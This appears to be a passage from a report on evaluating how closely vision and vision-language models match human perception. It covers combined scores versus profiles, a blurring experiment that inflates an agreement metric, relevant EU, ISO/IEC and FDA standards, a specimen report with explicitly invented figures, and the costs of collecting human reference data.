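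In the real data, the ranking based on standard deviations had a rank correlation of 0.92 with Brain-Score's own ranking, but the ranking based on average ranks had a correlation of only 0.47. At 0.47, about a third of all pairs of models swap places. Ahlert and colleagues describe the differences in order as arguably not dramatic, but a third of pairs is a lot for a choice that has nothing to do with the models.

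*Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Models?* (Hesse et al., 2025) compares 326 image classifiers on nine qualities, including accuracy, robustness, calibration and fairness. It also proposes a combined score with weights that users can adjust to their needs. The weights make the users' priorities visible, but a strong result on one quality can still offset a poor result on another.

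A profile, which lists each score separately, avoids this problem. It also suits human alignment better, since a photo library and a chart-reading tool need different kinds of agreement with people. Its weakness is that almost every model will score well on some measure. If ten equally good models compete on eight unrelated measures, each model has a 57% chance of coming first on at least one, and its developer can advertise that result. Developers should therefore name the main measure for the intended use before testing, and publish the other scores too, good or bad.

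### Raising a score by blurring the images

The blurring experiment by Wolff and colleagues shows how easily an alignment score can rise. It began with Imagen, an image generator that held the record κ on model-vs-human. Other researchers had suggested that Imagen was human-like because it had learned to generate images. Wolff and colleagues noticed that it also shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, so they removed detail from the images they gave to an ordinary vision-language model:

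| | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| Vision-language model, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Same model, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| Same model, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

For pictures whose shape and texture conflict, shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, out of all answers that follow either one. Blurring closed more than half of the gap in κ between the model and people without retraining. It also helped almost all the other models in the study, although too much blur lowered κ again.

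One interpretation is that the filter makes the model's responses more human-like by removing detail that people cannot use in a 200-millisecond glimpse. The best evidence for this is a filter that the researchers based on earlier measurements of human contrast sensitivity. It gave a κ of 0.365, almost the same as the best blur, even though nobody had tuned it to the model-vs-human responses.

The result may instead expose a weakness in the test. The network itself did not change, and its accuracy fell. The researchers also chose the strength of the blur by its κ on the same images that they report. A filter they trained directly reached a κ of 0.38, but they trained and scored it on the same human responses. Shape bias is even easier to inflate because it excludes answers that match neither shape nor texture. A model that follows the shape in 100 of 1,200 pictures and matches neither shape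 nor texture in the other 1,100 has a perfect shape bias.

The contrast-sensitivity result makes the first interpretation more convincing for pictures that people see for only 200 milliseconds. Blur may not help elsewhere. For example, people can study a chart for as long as they like, and blurring it may make the axis labels unreadable. Researchers could test this interpretation by varying the viewing time and the size of the pictures. If the filter imitates the limits of human vision, the best blur should become weaker as people see more detail. Wolff and colleagues did not try longer viewing times, partly because people would then make too few errors, but harder images might solve that problem.

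Developers should disclose any filter, choose its strength on separate images, and publish accuracy and κ with and without it. If they claim that a new training method makes a model's perception more human-like, they should also show that it raises κ more than blurring does.

### What laws and standards require now

None of the main rules and standards lists agreement with human perception among its measures, although some of them contain useful tools for it.

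*Article 15* of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as AI in some medical devices. It requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and developers must state in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it. The article does not specify a measure, but it requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant aspects of performance. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu says the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

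*Recital 74* on artificialintelligenceact.eu ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's intended purpose. If a system is meant to predict how viewers will respond, its accuracy is how well its predictions match their responses, so a developer could reasonably report human alignment under Article 15. But many human-facing tools, including most that describe charts, are probably not high-risk, so Article 15 would not require their developers to report accuracy.

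European standards bodies are drafting more detailed rules in CEN-CENELEC's *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026). The draft rules out a single universal measure and lists 39 entries, from accuracy and calibration error to measures of how well a system tracks moving objects. None of them compares a model's errors with people's. The closest are SSIM and LPIPS, two measures of image similarity designed to approximate human judgements. The draft covers only automated methods, though it notes that some others rely on human judgement. It also mentions image captioning as a task with several acceptable answers, but its table of contents has no section on evaluating captions.

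Two of the draft's requirements would suit alignment scores well. Every numerical result must be reproducible, and software must guard against undefined results such as division by zero, which occurs in κ when both observers have perfect accuracy. The draft has been open for comment since March 2026, and CEN plans to publish the final version in March 2027.

The international specification is ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022). It defines accuracy in the usual way and warns that accuracy alone can mislead, for instance when one category is much more common than the others. It includes measures of distance between distributions and a statistical test for comparing two classifiers on the same samples. It also mentions Cohen's kappa for checking how well annotators agree on the reference labels. A tester could also use kappa to compare a model with people.

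According to the specification, testers should also not attribute a difference in performance to the models themselves if preprocessing favours one model over another. This advice applies to the blurring experiment. A broader standard, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), is due to replace the specification but is still a draft.

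US rules for one type of medical software require evidence that it helps people perform better, but not that it perceives images as people do. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images. Regulations require developers to show that the software improves the performance of clinicians who read the images, using suitable measures of diagnostic accuracy and enough cases from important patient groups. The guidance, which is not binding, recommends how to run reader studies, in which clinicians interpret images with the software's help. It notes that results can depend on when the marks appear, how many there are and what they look like.

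A reader study tests the person and the software together, so software that marks only what clinicians would have noticed anyway doesn't improve the results. The same method would work well outside medicine, because it directly measures whether a tool helps its users.

Model cards are short documents that developers publish with a model to describe its intended use, test data and results. They are the most flexible option because developers could add alignment scores to one without waiting for a new standard. FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example model card. US requirements for AI devices may also become more specific, since *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

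### A specimen report

The following example uses invented numbers for an invented model that describes news charts to blind and low-vision readers. The test has 1,000 charts, each with a question that has four possible answers, such as whether sales rose slightly, rose sharply, fell or stayed flat. The tester asks the model each question and records the probability it gives to each answer.

The tester shows the same 10% rise with more and more of the vertical axis cut off to find the boundary between "slightly" and "sharply". At 0% truncation the axis starts at zero, and at 100% it starts at the smallest value in the chart, which makes the rise look steepest.

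The last column names a source that supports including the line. "Suggestion" marks lines that no source here recommends for this kind of report.

| Line | Entry (invented) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Blind and low-vision readers of news websites | Model cards |
| Test images | 1,000 charts that were not in the model's training data | ISO/IEC; Klein and colleagues for the number |
| Human reference | 20 sighted news readers, who each saw every chart for up to 15 seconds | Suggestion |
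| Accuracy | Model 88% (95% interval 86% to 90%); people 78% | ISO/IEC for the model's accuracy; Klein and colleagues for comparing it with people's |
| Error consistency | κ = 0.31 (0.26 to 0.36); human-human ceiling 0.45; highest κ these accuracies allow 0.65 | Klein and colleagues |
| Boundary shift | People switch to "sharply" at 45%, the model at 70%; similar gaps for line and bar charts | Suggestion, with the method of Hu and colleagues |
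| Distribution distance | Average total variation distance 0.19; a perfect model would score about 0.08 with 20 people | Baan and colleagues for comparing distributions item by item |
| Effect of blurring | κ rises to 0.34; accuracy falls to 74% | Suggestion, after Wolff and colleagues |
| Wanted departures from people | Most people misread 120 charts; the model should answer all of these correctly and does so for 60 | Suggestion |
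| Benefit to users | 30 blind and low-vision readers answered 84% of questions correctly from the descriptions | FDA, adapted from radiology |

This model is more accurate than people overall, but it still misreads half of the charts that most people get wrong. These errors are the most urgent problem because a blind reader cannot check the description against the chart. Raising κ towards 0.45 should not be the goal here, since the model could do that by making more of the mistakes that people make.

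The boundary shift suggests a different improvement. When 45% to 70% of the axis is missing, most sighted readers see a sharp rise and the model reports a slight one. The model's report is accurate, so moving its boundary to match theirs would make its descriptions worse. A better description would give the actual increase and add that the chart makes it look steep.

A model that screens charts before publication is meant to predict what sighted readers will conclude. If it produced the same results, the boundary shift would be a fault, and the report would have no line on wanted departures.

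### What the human data would cost

If 20 people each spend 15 seconds on each of 1,000 charts, the work takes about 83 hours in total and costs $1,250 at an assumed $15 an hour. The online expression and digit studies each excluded more than a third of their participants. Recruiting 32 people to keep 20, to allow for similar losses, would raise the cost to $2,000. If the 30 blind and low-vision readers each spend an hour and a half at $40 an hour, that adds $1,800.

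Experts cost much more. If six dermatologists each spend one minute per image on 1,000 images, they work a total of 100 hours, which costs $20,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. Recruiting them may be harder than paying them, which helps explain why many medical datasets have only a few opinions per image.

A smaller test saves money but gives less precise estimates. With 200 charts instead of 1,000, the margin of error for κ in the specimen would grow from 0.05 to about 0.11, so the model could no longer be clearly distinguished from one at the human-human ceiling. Dropping a line from the report would be better than making the κ estimate this imprecise.

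Reusing the sighted readers' answers, which don't depend on the model, would save more. If ten developers shared the $2,000 cost, each would pay $200. Each would still pay for its own test with blind and low-vision readers, because that test depends on the model's descriptions.
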